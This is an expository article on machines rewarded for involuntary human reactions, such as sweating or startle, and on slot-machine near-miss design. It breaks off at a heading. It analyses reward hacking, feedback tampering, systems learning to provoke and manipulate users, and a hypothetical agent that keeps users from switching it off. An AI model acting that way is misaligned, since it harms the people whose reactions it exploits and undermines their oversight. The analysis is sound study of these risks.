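# Machines rewarded on involuntary human reactions, and whether they learn to provoke them

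## Involuntary reactions and how machines are rewarded on them

Some computer systems measure involuntary bodily reactions, such as sweating or widening pupils, and use the readings to select what to show the person next. *Biofeedback in Gameplay* (Ambinder, 2011) described an early example from the game company Valve. In Valve's zombie shooter *Left 4 Dead 2*, a program called the AI Director controls when enemies attack, where weapons and medical supplies are placed, and when a boss monster appears. The Director continuously estimates each player's arousal, meaning the strength of their emotional state. The estimate rises when the player's character gets hurt and then decays, so the game alternates between peaks and lulls. Ambinder's team replaced this estimate with readings from a sweat sensor. Tom's Hardware's *Game Developers Conference 2011* reported that the readings then affected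 when hordes arrived and which boss the player met.

Players enjoyed the sensor version more than the ordinary one. It is harder to say why, because in Ambinder's figures no feature of the sweat signal correlated with the players' survey answers more strongly than 0.39, on a scale where 1 is a perfect correlation.

Valve's designers wrote the Director's rules by hand, and nothing in it learned. The question here is whether a system that does learn, and gets a higher score whenever a person sweats, startles or smiles, will find ways to produce the reaction itself, whatever that does to the person.

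Even fixed rules can push a reaction further than the designers intended. In a second Valve experiment, players had 240 seconds to kill 100 enemies, and the clock ran faster as their sweating increased. The faster clock raised their arousal, which sped up the clock again. Ambinder's team had to add a decay factor to damp the effect. Both games are closed loops, set-ups in which the measured reaction determines what the person encounters next.

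A machine provokes a reaction when it produces the rewarded reaction without producing what the designers meant it to indicate. Suppose the makers of a racing game treat sweating as a sign of excitement. If players sweat more because the makers built a better jump, the game has earned the reaction. But the sensor would show the same rise if a confusing level had infuriated them. Testers of the off-road racer *Pure* recorded both kinds of peak, according to UXPA Magazine's *Using Biometrics to Reveal Insights into the Player Experience*, and had to replay the moments to the player and ask which was which. Slot machines have two much-studied candidates for provocation: the near-miss, a losing outcome that looks close to a win, and the loss disguised as a win, a payout smaller than the stake that comes with the lights and sounds of a win.

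### How much control people have

An involuntary reaction is a bodily or brain response that a person does not choose. These reactions range from true reflexes to learned arousal. Smiles and laughter are borderline cases because people can often suppress or fake them.

People have the least control over startle, which *Affective Eye Contact* defines as an automatic defensive reaction to abrupt and strong stimuli. Researchers usually trigger it with a burst of noise and record the blink through electrodes near the eye. In *Facial Expression Recognition, Fear Conditioning, and Startle Modulation in Female Subjects*, the burst reached 97 decibels, and the researchers looked for the blink between 30 and 100 milliseconds later, too soon for a person to have decided to blink. Unpleasant surroundings make the blink stronger, and people do not do this on purpose. In *Effect of Emotional Picture Viewing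 on Voluntary Eyeblinks*, startle blinks were larger during unpleasant pictures than during neutral ones, but the pictures did not change the size of deliberate blinks.

People have a little more control over their pupils. Pupils always shrink in bright light, but *Pupillometry* (Mathôt, 2018) reviews experiments in which people altered this response by shifting their attention without moving their eyes, and one in which pupils shrank when people imagined a sunny sky. These effects are small, generally under about 5 per cent of pupil size.

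Arousal often depends on what a person has learned to expect. The man who tested *Pure* enjoyed the jumps on its first track, and his arousal rose during the countdown to the second, which turned out to have no jumps. Conscious thought has some part in this. *Fear conditioning of SCR but not the startle reflex requires conscious discrimination* found that a learned threat affected people's sweating only if they could consciously tell threat from safety, but affected their startle reflex even if they couldn't.

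Spontaneous and deliberate laughter look alike from outside, but *Perception of group membership from spontaneous and volitional laughter* explains that the first depends on an old midline brain system for innate calls and the second on the motor regions that also handle speech. *Robert Provine*, an article on the laughter researcher, describes laughs that break out even as a broadcaster tries to stop them, and suggests that much laughter in conversation mixes the two systems. Voluntary control matters when a machine is rewarded for a reaction, because people can then withhold it. Someone who finds out that a machine's score depends on smiles can stop smiling at it, at least some of the time, but nobody can decide not to blink at a sudden bang.

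Reactions also differ in how much they habituate, or weaken when their trigger recurs. Startle habituates, which is why the experiment with the 97-decibel noise used it on only 30 of its 45 pictures. *The pupil's response to affective pictures* (Snowden, O'Farrell and colleagues, 2016) found that the pupil's response to emotional pictures did not fade with repetition. A system rewarded for startling people would therefore have to keep changing its triggers, while one rewarded for pupil responses might be able to reuse the same ones.

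### What each sensor measures

*Cognitive state monitoring for neuroadaptive information visualization* (Idesis, Kassinopoulos and colleagues, 2026) lists skin conductance among the most popular of these signals, partly because the equipment is cheap. The sympathetic nerves, which ready the body for action, make glands in the palms and soles sweat. Sweat conducts electricity, so a device can detect the change by passing a tiny current between two electrodes, usually on the fingers. The slow-moving baseline is called the skin conductance level, and a brief rise above it is a skin conductance response. *Enhancing precision in human neuroscience* reports that the response begins about one second after its trigger, or half a second after an intense one.

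Psychologists commonly describe an emotion by its arousal and its valence, which is how pleasant or unpleasant it is. Skin conductance tracks arousal but not valence. Wu, Van Dijk and colleagues (2015), in *Missed losses loom larger than missed gains*, had 51 students bet on a wheel of fortune that could win or lose them ten times their stake. Skin conductance rose with the size of both wins and losses, about three times as steeply for losses. It also rose after spins that stopped just short of a win. The students also rated how lucky they felt, and wins and losses moved these ratings in opposite directions by similar amounts. A machine rewarded only on skin conductance would get more reward in this game by making people lose.

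Emotion is only one cause of sweating. *Innovations in Electrodermal Activity Data Collection and Signal Processing* lists body temperature, large movements, fine hand movements and attention as others. The delay is also a problem, because several things may have happened by the time the response arrives. Wu and colleagues left ten seconds between spins so that the signal could recover, which is too long a pause for an action game.

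Heart rate is measured with electrodes on the chest or a light sensor on the wrist or finger. Parasympathetic nerves slow the heart and sympathetic nerves speed it up, whereas sweat glands have only sympathetic nerves. *Perceiving blocks of emotional pictures and sounds* puts the parasympathetic effects on a scale of milliseconds and the sympathetic effects on a scale of seconds. Because both sets of nerves act on the heart, a change in heart rate is hard to interpret. In that paper's experiment, people's hearts slowed while their skin conductance showed rising arousal. Over two minutes, the effects on the heart tended to fade and the effect on skin conductance grew. Heart rate also doesn't show whether an emotion is pleasant or unpleasant. The maker of *Nevermind*, a horror game that treats a raised heart rate as fear, warned in Game Developer that a particularly hard maze could cause false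 positives.

An infrared camera can measure pupil size. According to Mathôt, the pupil begins to shrink about 0.2 seconds after exposure to light, and its widening after a sudden event peaks at 0.5 to 1 second. Emotion changes pupil size much less than light does, so a brighter screen can hide the emotional effect. Mental effort also widens the pupil. *Emotional Modulation of the Pupil Response in Psychopathy* notes that pleasant and unpleasant things both widen it. It adds that people rate pictures of babies and cute animals as arousing, yet their pupils widen most for threats, sex and violence. A reward based on pupil size would therefore favour threats, sex and violence even over other things that people call arousing.

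Software can classify facial expressions from camera images, or electrodes can record the muscles directly. Ambinder lists facial expression as an immediate index of both valence and arousal, but the link between expression and feeling is loose. According to a Northeastern University summary of a review by the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues, the way people express anger, fear or happiness varies with culture and situation, and even between people going through the same event. People also scowl for reasons other than anger. Video game players often show no expression, which is one reason reading faces works badly in game testing, according to UXPA Magazine.

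Sensors of brain activity can capture either its timing or its location well, but not both. Electroencephalography (EEG) records voltages at the scalp and can follow changes within a fraction of a second, such as a well-known peak about 300 milliseconds after an unexpected tone. *Inferring neural sources from electroencephalography* (Phillips, Vakilna and colleagues, 2026) explains that each signal sums the activity of millions of connections between nerve cells, and that many different patterns inside the head could produce the same voltages outside it. EEG is therefore poor at showing where activity occurs, especially deep in the brain.

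Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) locates brain activity far better by detecting changes in blood oxygen. It needs a scanner, usually a large one, and its timing is limited because blood takes seconds to respond, however fast the scanner samples. Functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS) uses wearable equipment to measure blood oxygen with light shone through the skull. According to Idesis and colleagues, its signal peaks five to six seconds after a brief trigger and it reaches a depth of about 1.5 centimetres, so it registers only the surface of the brain. Heartbeat and breathing contaminate the signal, and *Towards the use of functional near-infrared spectroscopy as an assessment tool* states that tasks must last 10 to 30 seconds to produce a robust response. Interpretation is also unsettled, since some of the mental fatigue studies that Idesis and colleagues reviewed found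 that oxygenated blood at the front of the brain rose with tiredness, while others found that it fell.

### Reward, proxy and trial and error

A reward is the number that a learning system's training increases. Chu, Gottumukkala and Barhorst (2025), in *Towards an Adaptive Social Game-Playing Robot*, wrote one out for a robot that plays checkers:

$$\text{reward} = \tfrac{1}{3}\,(\text{GameScore} + 2 \times \text{EmoScore})$$

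$$\text{EmoScore} = \text{FaceScore} \times (1 - e^{-n})$$

GameScore is +1 when the human is losing and −1 when the human is winning, which keeps the robot competitive. FaceScore is +1 for a happy face and −1 for an angry one, and *n* counts skin conductance responses. With a happy face, one response gives an EmoScore of 0.63, three give 0.95, and a fourth adds only 0.03. Skin conductance doesn't show whether a feeling is good or bad, so the score relies on the face for that. This works only as well as the software reads faces, and a nervous smile from a sweating player would score as highly as a happy one.

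Reinforcement learning is a standard way to train a system on a measure of an involuntary reaction. The system tries actions, receives rewards and shifts towards the actions that brought the most reward. *Personalizing Exposure Therapy via Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoudi-Nejad, Guzdial and Boulanger, 2025) used it to control a virtual spider intended for treating phobias. The spider had six adjustable features, including size, hairiness and distance, which allowed 486 combinations. The program changed one feature at a time, measured the person's skin conductance and kept a table of how well each change had worked. It generally made the change with the best record, but 5 per cent of the time it tried one at random in case something else worked better. In a trial with 22 people who had no spider phobia, the program raised skin conductance in all of them when set to produce high anxiety. A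 program with fixed rules did so in 72 per cent.

This reward was highest at an anxiety level that a therapist would choose and fell on either side, so the program gained nothing by frightening people beyond that level. A reward that simply grows with arousal has no such limit. Some games also aim for a set level of arousal. Parnandi, Son and Gutierrez-Osuna (2018), in *A Control-Theoretic Approach to Adaptive Physiological Games*, adjusted car speed, road visibility and steering jitter to keep a driver's arousal steady. *HeartFortress*, a game described in *Mapping the Landscape of Affective Extended Reality* (2026), slows its enemies when the player's heart rate is high and sends more of them when skin conductance shows arousal falling.

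Nearly all these rewards are proxies, measurable stand-ins for what the designer cares about. Fear was the spider program's actual task, but it stood in for recovery from a phobia, which Mahmoudi-Nejad and colleagues did not test. A system is reward hacking when it scores well on the proxy but misses the purpose behind it. Provoking people's reflexes to earn reward is one form of this. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) gives the classic example, a program trained on a boat-racing game in which players score points by hitting targets. The researchers assumed that a high score meant a good race. Instead, the program circled endlessly in a lagoon, hitting three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, rammed other boats and never finished the course, yet it scored on average 20 per cent more than human players.

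Design teams can do this as well as learning algorithms. An optimizer is any process that keeps changing what it does to raise a score, and a team that tests a game on players, looks for peaks in their skin conductance and revises the dull parts fits that description. The *Pure* testers had a safeguard because they asked the player about each peak afterwards. This added considered judgment, which is what a person says about an experience after having time to think about it. Considered judgment has faults too. UXPA Magazine reports that players asked to graph a session they have just finished almost always draw a single peak or trough, and that some adjust their answers to please the tester.

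### Where the reward comes from

A reward can depend on a reaction in three ways, and the evidence for provocation differs between them.

With live measurement, a sensor reads the person while the system runs. The sweat-driven version of *Left 4 Dead 2* used this method, as did an experiment analysed in *Multimodal Physiological Decoding Reveals Individualized Arousal Dynamics in Closed-Loop Neurofeedback* (2026), in which 16 people flew a virtual aircraft while the loudness of a heartbeat sound followed their arousal as decoded from EEG. Learning this way is slow, and a person experiences every failed attempt. Chu and colleagues avoided that risk by having their robot act at random against five people and training on the recordings, 232 steps in all. This still counts as live measurement because sensors supplied the emotional part of the reward, even though the learning came later. They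 judged the trained controllers by how well these predicted the recorded rewards, which does not show how people would react to one in play.

A response model replaces the sensor by predicting a person's bodily or brain reaction to a stimulus, and the optimizer works on that prediction. The ordinary AI Director contains a crude response model, which estimates arousal from injuries in the game. Since no person has to be present, an optimizer can try far more stimuli than any volunteer would sit through. But it can also select stimuli for which the model predicts a strong reaction that real people don't have, so a high predicted reaction is weak evidence until someone measures people's actual reactions.

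In the remaining set-up, a behaviour such as a click or a rating stands in for the reaction. Behaviour is by far the easiest signal to collect and needs no sensor. But people click for many reasons, so a system that learns to get clicks may or may not do so through arousal. Its results are evidence about involuntary reactions only to the extent that someone has shown that the click and the reaction tend to occur together.

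## Why this kind of reward can favour provocation

The argument that a reward for involuntary reactions leads to provocation is much the same whether the number comes from a sensor, a response model or a click. It has four steps:

1. The system's actions affect the reaction that earns it reward.
2. Some of those actions produce the reaction without the good that the designers meant it to indicate.
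3. While learning, the system tries one of these actions.
4. The action earns more reward than the alternatives, so training makes the system choose it more often.

The system doesn't need a concept of fear for this to happen, and nobody needs to want people frightened.

A single number records so little that some actions can probably raise it without doing the good it was meant to measure. A reward based on skin conductance, for example, does not distinguish excitement from fury. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, proposes a general "proxy compression hypothesis", which holds that when designers combine many qualities into one score, some bad behaviour scores as well as good behaviour, and stronger training pushes systems towards it. Learning systems also tend to experiment on purpose, as the spider program did, and to repeat what earns reward. In *Reinforcement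 Learning from User Feedback* (2025), a chatbot trained to attract users' "Love Reactions" went from using the word "bye" in 0.72 per cent of its responses to 2.8 per cent, because phrases like "bye, sending love!" had often earned those reactions.

### A noise that wears off

This kind of reward can favour provocation even when people habituate, so that repeating a provocation earns less reward. An invented game illustrates this. Once a minute, the game plays either a puzzle or a sudden noise. A puzzle produces 0.4 units of arousal, and the player values it at +2. A fresh noise produces 1.0 unit of arousal, and the player values it at −1. Each noise halves the arousal the next one produces, but the effect recovers fully after two minutes without a noise. The player's dislike does not fade. The game is rewarded only for arousal.

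| What the game plays, repeatedly | Arousal per minute | Enjoyment per minute |
|---|---|---|
| Puzzles only | 0.4 | +2 |
| Noise, puzzle, puzzle | 0.6 | +1 |
| Noise, noise, puzzle, puzzle | 0.575 | +0.5 |

A system that plans ahead plays one noise and then presents two puzzles, which earns an average of (1.0 + 0.4 + 0.4) / 3 = 0.6. The puzzles fill the time while the reaction to the noise recovers. Habituation has made the system space the noises out, not stop playing them. Slower recovery wouldn't change this. If recovery took nine minutes, one noise followed by nine puzzles would still average 0.46, more than the 0.4 from puzzles alone.

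Making the agent short-sighted doesn't help either. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) points out that systems optimising over long periods have more opportunities to manipulate, because a recommender system cannot get someone addicted in a single step. But startling someone earns reward immediately. An agent that looks only one minute ahead plays a noise for 1.0, then another for 0.5, which is still more than the 0.4 from a puzzle. It turns to puzzles only when a third noise would bring 0.25. It earns less reward than the planner and leaves the player worse off.

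The closest published model is that of Liu, Kılınç-Karzan and colleagues (2020), in *Rebounding Bandits for Modeling Satiation Effects*. They studied a system that repeatedly chooses among options, such as songs, that people tire of and then come to like again:

$$\text{reward}_t = b - \lambda s_t, \qquad s_t = \gamma\,(s_{t-1} + u_{t-1})$$

Here *b* is the option's reward when fresh, *s* is how tired of it the person is, and λ is how much that tiredness matters. The term *u* is 1 if the system used the option in the previous step and 0 if it didn't, and γ, which is below 1, sets how much tiredness carries over. Liu and colleagues showed that always taking the currently best option is not optimal in general, because letting a favourite recover can increase the total reward. But they proved that this strategy is optimal when all the options are equally good and wear off in the same way, and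 that the system then cycles through them.

Their model concerns enjoyment, not startle, but the cycling result has an unpleasant counterpart in the invented game. If the game has three different noises, and getting used to one does not dull the reaction to the others, it can play them in rotation so that the reaction to each has two minutes to recover. Arousal is then 1.0 every minute, enjoyment is −1, and the game no longer uses puzzles.

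### Two paths to the same reward

Everitt and Hutter (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse such cases with causal influence diagrams. In these diagrams, squares stand for an agent's decisions, circles for events in the world and diamonds for rewards, and arrows show what affects what. An agent can influence only what lies downstream of its decisions, and it gains only by influencing what lies upstream of its reward. Anything on a path between the two is therefore something the agent may have an incentive to control. (There is an exception for paths that run back through the agent's own later decisions. In that case its only reason to influence the thing is to get better information.) The invented game has two paths:

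$$\text{action} \rightarrow \text{enjoyment} \rightarrow \text{arousal} \rightarrow \text{reward}$$

$$\text{action} \rightarrow \text{startle} \rightarrow \text{arousal} \rightarrow \text{reward}$$

The designers intended the system to raise people's arousal through enjoyment. But the reward depends only on arousal, so startling people earns the same reward if it raises arousal equally, and a higher one if it raises arousal more.

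Everitt and Hutter distinguish reward gaming, in which an agent exploits a mistake in the reward as written, from reward tampering, in which it interferes with the process that produces the reward. Provocation can be either. If the designers specified "arousal" when they wanted enjoyment, using a sudden noise to raise arousal is reward gaming. If they meant the sensor reading to serve as the player's feedback on the game, the noise corrupts that feedback, which Everitt and Hutter call feedback tampering. A system that turned up the heating to make the player sweat would be tampering with the reward's input, because the reading would rise without any arousal. The distinction matters in practice because a fix that Everitt and Hutter endorse for faked inputs does not, by their own account, address other kinds of gaming.

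One illustration of feedback tampering is a small grid world in which an agent carries rocks and diamonds to a goal area. To learn which of these its user wants, the agent can visit an expert, who answers correctly, or a fool, who is happy with anything. It will usually earn more by visiting the fool and delivering both. Startle is like the fool's answer, because people blink at a bang whether or not they like a game.

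The diagrams describe what a very capable agent would have reason to do. Everitt and Hutter say that real behaviour also depends on the training algorithm, the data and even the random seed. Carroll and colleagues add that a system may never act on an incentive because it has too little data, training or capacity, or because it settles on another strategy that works well enough.

### When a proxy is hackable

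A path through startle does not by itself mean that the player ends up worse off. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give a precise condition for when that could happen. They compare two rewards by how they rank policies, a policy being a system's rule for choosing actions. Write *J*₁(π) for the true reward that policy π can expect to earn and *J*₂(π) for its expected proxy reward. The two rewards are hackable if there are policies π and π′ such that

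$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

The condition holds when π earns more proxy reward than π′ but less true reward. The invented game meets it if π is "noise, puzzle, puzzle" and π′ is "puzzles only", since π earns more proxy reward (0.6 against 0.4) but less true reward (1 against 2).

Incomplete proxies can pass this test. Skalse and colleagues imagine a cleaning robot in a house whose owner cares equally about the attic, the bedroom and the kitchen. A reward for cleaning the attic and bedroom is unhackable, because it never ranks a worse job above a better one. A reward for cleaning the attic alone is hackable, because it ranks cleaning only the attic above cleaning the other two rooms.

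Skalse and colleagues proved that if a system can mix its actions in any proportions, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does or gives every policy the same score. But if the system chooses from a finite list of policies, useful unhackable proxies always exist.

Another invented game shows the difference. It offers a pause (arousal 0, enjoyment 0), a puzzle (0.4, +2) and a race (0.8, +3). If the system must pick one activity and stick to it, arousal ranks the three in the same order as enjoyment, so the proxy is unhackable. If the system can choose again each minute, it could race 55 per cent of the time and pause for the rest. This mix averages 0.44 arousal, more than the puzzle, but only 1.65 enjoyment, less than the puzzle, so the proxy is now hackable. Yet the policy with the most arousal is still to race all the time, which the player also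 enjoys most, so a system that trained for long enough would do no harm.

Hackability is thus a weak warning, and Skalse and colleagues call it "far from a guarantee of hacking". *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a less strict test, under which a system is hacking only if it does worse on the true reward than some reference policy. For a self-driving car, the reference could be ordinary human driving. With "puzzles only" as the reference, "noise, puzzle, puzzle" fails this test and constant racing passes it.

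Skalse and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers deliberately built flawed proxy rewards, and systems hacked them in five of nine settings. Skalse and colleagues also describe cases in which the proxy and true rewards rose together for a while before the true reward suddenly collapsed. A game could therefore spend its early training learning to pick better puzzles, and pass every test, before it learned to use the noise.

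### Where the argument can fail

Random error in the sensor offers less protection than one might expect. *On Training in Imagination* (2026) proves that errors averaging zero make the estimates of how to improve in REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning method, more variable but still right on average. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) similarly finds that when language models train on problems with checkable answers, errors change the speed of training but not its final result, as long as the reward still favours right answers on balance. In one case the training needed roughly twice as much computation.

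Experiments with the same kind of training suggest that noise does more harm. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports that models did measurably worse when 20 to 30 per cent of the data was noisy, and that any level of error did some damage. None of these papers used bodily signals. If their results carry over, a poor sensor would slow or weaken the learning of provocation, along with any good behaviour the reward was meant to teach. Many sensor errors are also not random. Fine hand movements raise skin conductance, so a system could learn to increase its reward by keeping the player's fingers moving.

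A narrow set of actions is better protection. The spider program could alter only its spider, so it could never have learned to use a sudden bang. Carroll and colleagues note more generally that a system with little power to influence people has little incentive to try. But designers have to judge every remaining action, including when it is used and what it is combined with, because a game with no sudden noises can still make people sweat by setting infuriating puzzles.

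The system may also never try the action. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, proved that a mistaken reward hardly matters if it applies only to actions that the system is very unlikely to take at the start. Training on the flawed reward stays within a distance ε of training on the correct one if

$$p_0 \le \frac{2\epsilon}{\Delta\, e^{10B^2T}}$$

where *p*₀ is the starting probability of the wrongly rewarded actions, Δ is the largest error in their reward, *T* is the length of training and *B* limits the size of the numbers that describe each action to the system. *T* appears in an exponent, so this guarantee shrinks quickly. With *B* equal to 1, each extra unit of training time cuts the permitted starting probability by a factor of about 22,000. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a system may overlook more common tricks too. Shang and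 colleagues also proved that middling options can trap a system for an arbitrarily long time if it already chooses them often. A game that starts out playing almost nothing but puzzles might stay with them for that reason.

These proofs cover a simplified learner that makes one kind of decision and improves it in tiny steps, so they are no reason for reassurance about a system that experiments at a fixed rate. If the invented game chose at random 5 per cent of the time, half of those random choices would be noises. In an hour of puzzles, it would have about a 78 per cent chance of playing at least one noise, and one would be enough to record a score of 1.0.

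### People who want to be frightened

Horror fans pay to be frightened, so a machine that frightens them may be giving them what they want. If a fan values each noise at +3, "noise, puzzle, puzzle" averages 2.33, which is better than puzzles alone. The system has not provoked this player in the sense used here, because the fright is part of why a fan plays the game.

Carroll and colleagues' account of manipulation supports the fan. They describe manipulation along four dimensions: whether the system has an incentive to influence the person, whether it pursues that influence systematically rather than by accident, how unaware the person is of it, and whether it does harm. They count influence as persuasion if people know about it and meaningfully assent to it. They also note that one broad definition of manipulation risks labelling a story that plays on emotions as harmful. Defining provocation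 so broadly that every jump scare counts as harmful would be the same mistake.

A sensor shows much the same startle in someone who loves the noise and someone who hates it, so arousal is not a good reward even though some players are horror fans. If a fraction *f* of the players are fans who value the noise at +3, and the rest value it at −1, its average value is 3*f* − (1 − *f*), or 4*f* − 1. This exceeds the puzzle's +2 only if more than three quarters of the players are fans. The system plays the same schedule whatever *f* is, and it keeps playing it to a fan who has had enough for one evening but still jumps.

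It is also unclear what the fan has agreed to. Carroll and colleagues leave open how much people must understand about a system before its influence stops being covert. They note that people might not know how it makes decisions, how it was trained or even that it exists. Someone who buys a ticket to a horror film knows roughly what to expect, but it is harder to agree in advance to a game that will learn which noise the player never gets used to. Asking players afterwards would separate many of the fans from the victims, but a reward based only on arousal doesn't take their answers into account.

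### How the harm could become severe

A game that annoys its player is far from catastrophic. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, argue that theoretical work often measures systems against the best possible result, which makes slightly disappointing systems look dangerous. They propose two other reference points. One is the value people would get with no system at all, and a system that falls below it does harm. The other is the value of a world whose course is unrelated to what people want, as if they had never improved it. A catastrophe is a large fall from the first towards the second. If a player would otherwise spend the time at 0, "noise, puzzle, puzzle" is still a benefit at +1. Rotating three noises, at −1, does harm, but it is closer to their example of a robot knocking over a vase than to a catastrophe.

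The argument that severe harm could result assumes conditions that the invented game lacks, one of which is scale. Suppose a thousand people play at once and every copy of the game uses and updates the same policy. With 5 per cent random choices, the copies would try about 25 noises a minute between them. They would apply what they learned from the first players to all the others, including anyone whom a sudden fright could injure. A shared policy would also let engineers who notice the problem correct it everywhere at once.

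Another condition is continuous sensing. Rosenberg (2026), in *AI-powered Augmented Reality as a Threat Vector for Human Manipulation*, compares the risk to a thermostat, which reads the temperature of a house and switches the heater to reach a target. In Rosenberg's scenario, an AI system monitors a person wearing glasses that blend computer-generated objects into the surroundings. The glasses track gaze, pupils and facial expression, and perhaps heart rate, skin conductance and EEG. The system tries to influence the wearer, detects the reaction, adjusts its tactics and repeats. For example, a customer in a coffeehouse overhears a computer-generated couple praising their new car. The couple talks about the engine because the system has detected that the customer pays attention to that topic.

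Rosenberg assumes that a paying sponsor sets the system's goal. The wearer's reactions guide the system but are not its reward, so a reaction that doesn't help to sell the car brings no reward. If the reactions were the reward, the same loop could run without a sponsor and might have no target at which to stop. Rosenberg also assumes that people will wear such glasses for much of the day and that software can read their reactions well. The argument rests on scenarios, not experiments, and at least one detail is doubtful. Rosenberg imagines the customer's pupils contracting at a provocative remark, but pupils generally widen in response to emotional material. A system learning by trial and error wouldn't need to be told in advance which way pupils move, but it would need reactions consistent enough to learn from.

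Harm may also build up too slowly for people to notice. In *Affective AI Safety*, Ifländer, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues (2026) define affective harm as an effect on someone's emotions, whether or not the person recognises it, that sets back their wellbeing, undermines their emotional autonomy, or impairs their ability to manage their feelings or act as themselves. They distinguish it from the behavioural harms covered by engagement research, such as spending too long on an app. A chatbot's reply depends on the user's emotional state and then alters that state, and they argue that over months this loop can change what a person cares about and even what they notice. Ordinary training would miss the change because the people who rate chatbot replies judge them one at a time, and they tend to reward warmth, validation and agreement.

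Ifländer and colleagues assume that small effects accumulate, and that a person's own emotional responses really do differ from those a system has shaped. Their evidence comes mostly from chatbots and recommender systems, not from bodily signals. They cite an analysis in which more than 70 per cent of chatbot messages were sycophantic, meaning that the chatbot validated the user whether or not this was accurate or appropriate. But all the users in that analysis had already had bad experiences, so the figure cannot show how common the harm is. If people can be harmed without recognising it, their considered judgment is a less reliable check than it was for the horror fan.

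The most serious condition is that the people whose reactions supply the reward are also supposed to correct the system. Everitt and Hutter explain that user feedback can normally fix reward gaming, because users who see a bad strategy can mark it down. Overseers whose feedback is a startle response can't do this, because they will blink even if they know what the system is doing. They can still shut the system down, and they have good reason to if they dislike what it is doing to them.

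When a machine provokes pleasant reactions, people lose a reason to switch it off. Everitt and Hutter describe a hypothetical agent that invents "hedonium", a drug that makes its user happy and likely to approve of anything, and supplies it without limit. The user's reaction and the user's deliberate verdict then both favour the agent, so nobody tries to switch it off. Everitt and Hutter also describe training schemes, including one they call uninfluenceable reward modelling, that would remove the agent's incentive to do this. No experiment has produced anything like hedonium, but the example suggests that severe cases of provocation depend less on fear, which people notice and resent, than on reactions they enjoy.

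## Slot-machine and game designs, and the reactions they produce

Two features of slot machines, the near-miss and the loss disguised as a win, can make a losing spin exciting. Much of what psychologists know about how these features affect the body comes from the University of Waterloo in Canada, where Mike Dixon, Kevin Harrigan and colleagues recorded players' sweating and heartbeats after individual spins.

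Harrigan and Dixon (2009), in *PAR Sheets, probabilities, and slot machine play*, used a freedom-of-information request to obtain the maker's design documents for four games in Ontario, and then played those games for about 60 hours. The two with mechanical reels allowed a spin about every six seconds. The two video games allowed one every three seconds, or 1,200 an hour, and players could cut that to 1.5 seconds by stopping the reels early. Stopping them only speeds up the game, because a random number generator decides each result. Players also can't see the odds, and versions of one game that looked identical paid back from 85 to 96.2 per cent of the money bet.

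### How designers make near-misses common

An old mechanical reel might have 22 stops, all equally likely to land on the payline, the row where matching symbols win. If each of three reels carries one jackpot symbol, the chance of a jackpot is 1 in 22 × 22 × 22, or 1 in 10,648. Each jackpot symbol is equally likely to land just above the payline, on it, or just below it, so players see it next to the line twice as often as on it.

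Computers let designers change these odds without changing the reel. In virtual reel mapping, the machine draws a random number, say from 1 to 64, and looks up the physical stop assigned to it. Designers can assign more numbers to some stops than to others. If the jackpot symbol gets one number, and the two stops that would leave it just above or below the payline get 12 between them, the symbol will land next to the payline 12 times as often as on it.

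| Outcome | Ordinary reels, 22 stops | Virtual reels, 64 numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Jackpot symbol on the payline, one reel | 1 in 22 (4.5%) | 1 in 64 (1.6%) |
| Jackpot symbol just above or below, one reel | 2 in 22 (9.1%) | 12 in 64 (18.8%) |
| At least one jackpot symbol in view, three reels | 36% | 49% |
| Jackpot, three reels | 1 in 10,648 | 1 in 262,144 |

The jackpot is now about 25 times rarer, but its symbol appears more often. All three reels show it on or beside the payline about once in 119 spins, or five times an hour at 600 spins an hour, while the jackpot itself comes about once in 437 hours. These odds are only an illustration, but Ontario did allow up to 12 appearances beside the payline for each one on it. *Slot Machine Structural Characteristics* (Harrigan, 2008) documents a 1989 ruling in which Nevada accepted the mapping technique.

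A near-miss on a slot machine gives the player no information about the next spin, which is an independent draw, whereas a basketball player whose shot hits the rim learns that the throw was nearly right.

### How players' bodies respond to near-misses

Clark, Lawrence and colleagues (2009), in *Gambling Near-Misses Enhance Motivation to Gamble and Recruit Win-Related Brain Circuitry*, tested people on a simplified slot machine with two reels. Players rated near-misses as more unpleasant than other losses, but near-misses made them more eager to continue. Brain scans showed that near-misses activated some of the same regions as wins.

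People may keep playing after a near-miss for at least two reasons. They may partly mistake it for a win because the two look alike, or it may frustrate them and they play on to escape the frustration. Dixon, Harrigan and colleagues (2011), in *Psychophysiological arousal signatures of near-misses in slot machine play*, reasoned that a near-miss should be no more arousing than a win if people mistake it for one, but could be more arousing if it frustrates them.

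They tested 65 people, from novices to problem gamblers, on a simulated machine with three reels. Each person played 240 spins, including 24 classic near-misses, in which two red sevens landed on the payline and the third stopped just off it. Players had to wait at least five seconds after each result so that their skin conductance could settle. The average responses, in microsiemens (a unit of electrical conductance), were:

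| Result | Skin conductance response |
|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 0.078 |
| Win | 0.094 |
| Near-miss | 0.868 |

The response to a near-miss was about nine times the response to a win. Players' hearts also slowed more after near-misses, a sign of attention. Dixon and colleagues found no reliable difference between novices and problem gamblers, so the reaction doesn't seem to depend on years of gambling.

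The result favours frustration, but the comparison gave near-misses an advantage. Apart from one jackpot halfway through, wins paid only 5, 15 or 25 credits, and Dixon and colleagues caution that larger wins might have produced responses closer to those for near-misses. Near-misses were also about half as common as wins, so their rarity may explain some of the response. The researchers also measured pupils but had to abandon the analysis because the near-misses were mostly red and the other results had different colours.

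The same laboratory then tested 122 players with wins of up to 250 credits. Skin conductance responses grew with the size of the win, and near-misses with jackpot symbols on the first two reels still produced larger responses than ordinary losses. This time the researchers also timed how long players waited before spinning again. People usually pause after a win, and longer after a bigger one. After this kind of near-miss, they waited less than after any win, and on one statistical test less than after an ordinary loss. The sweat response to a near-miss therefore resembled the response to a win, but the players' behaviour did not. The shorter wait may reflect frustration, since someone savouring a win has little reason to hurry.

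### How a loss can look like a win

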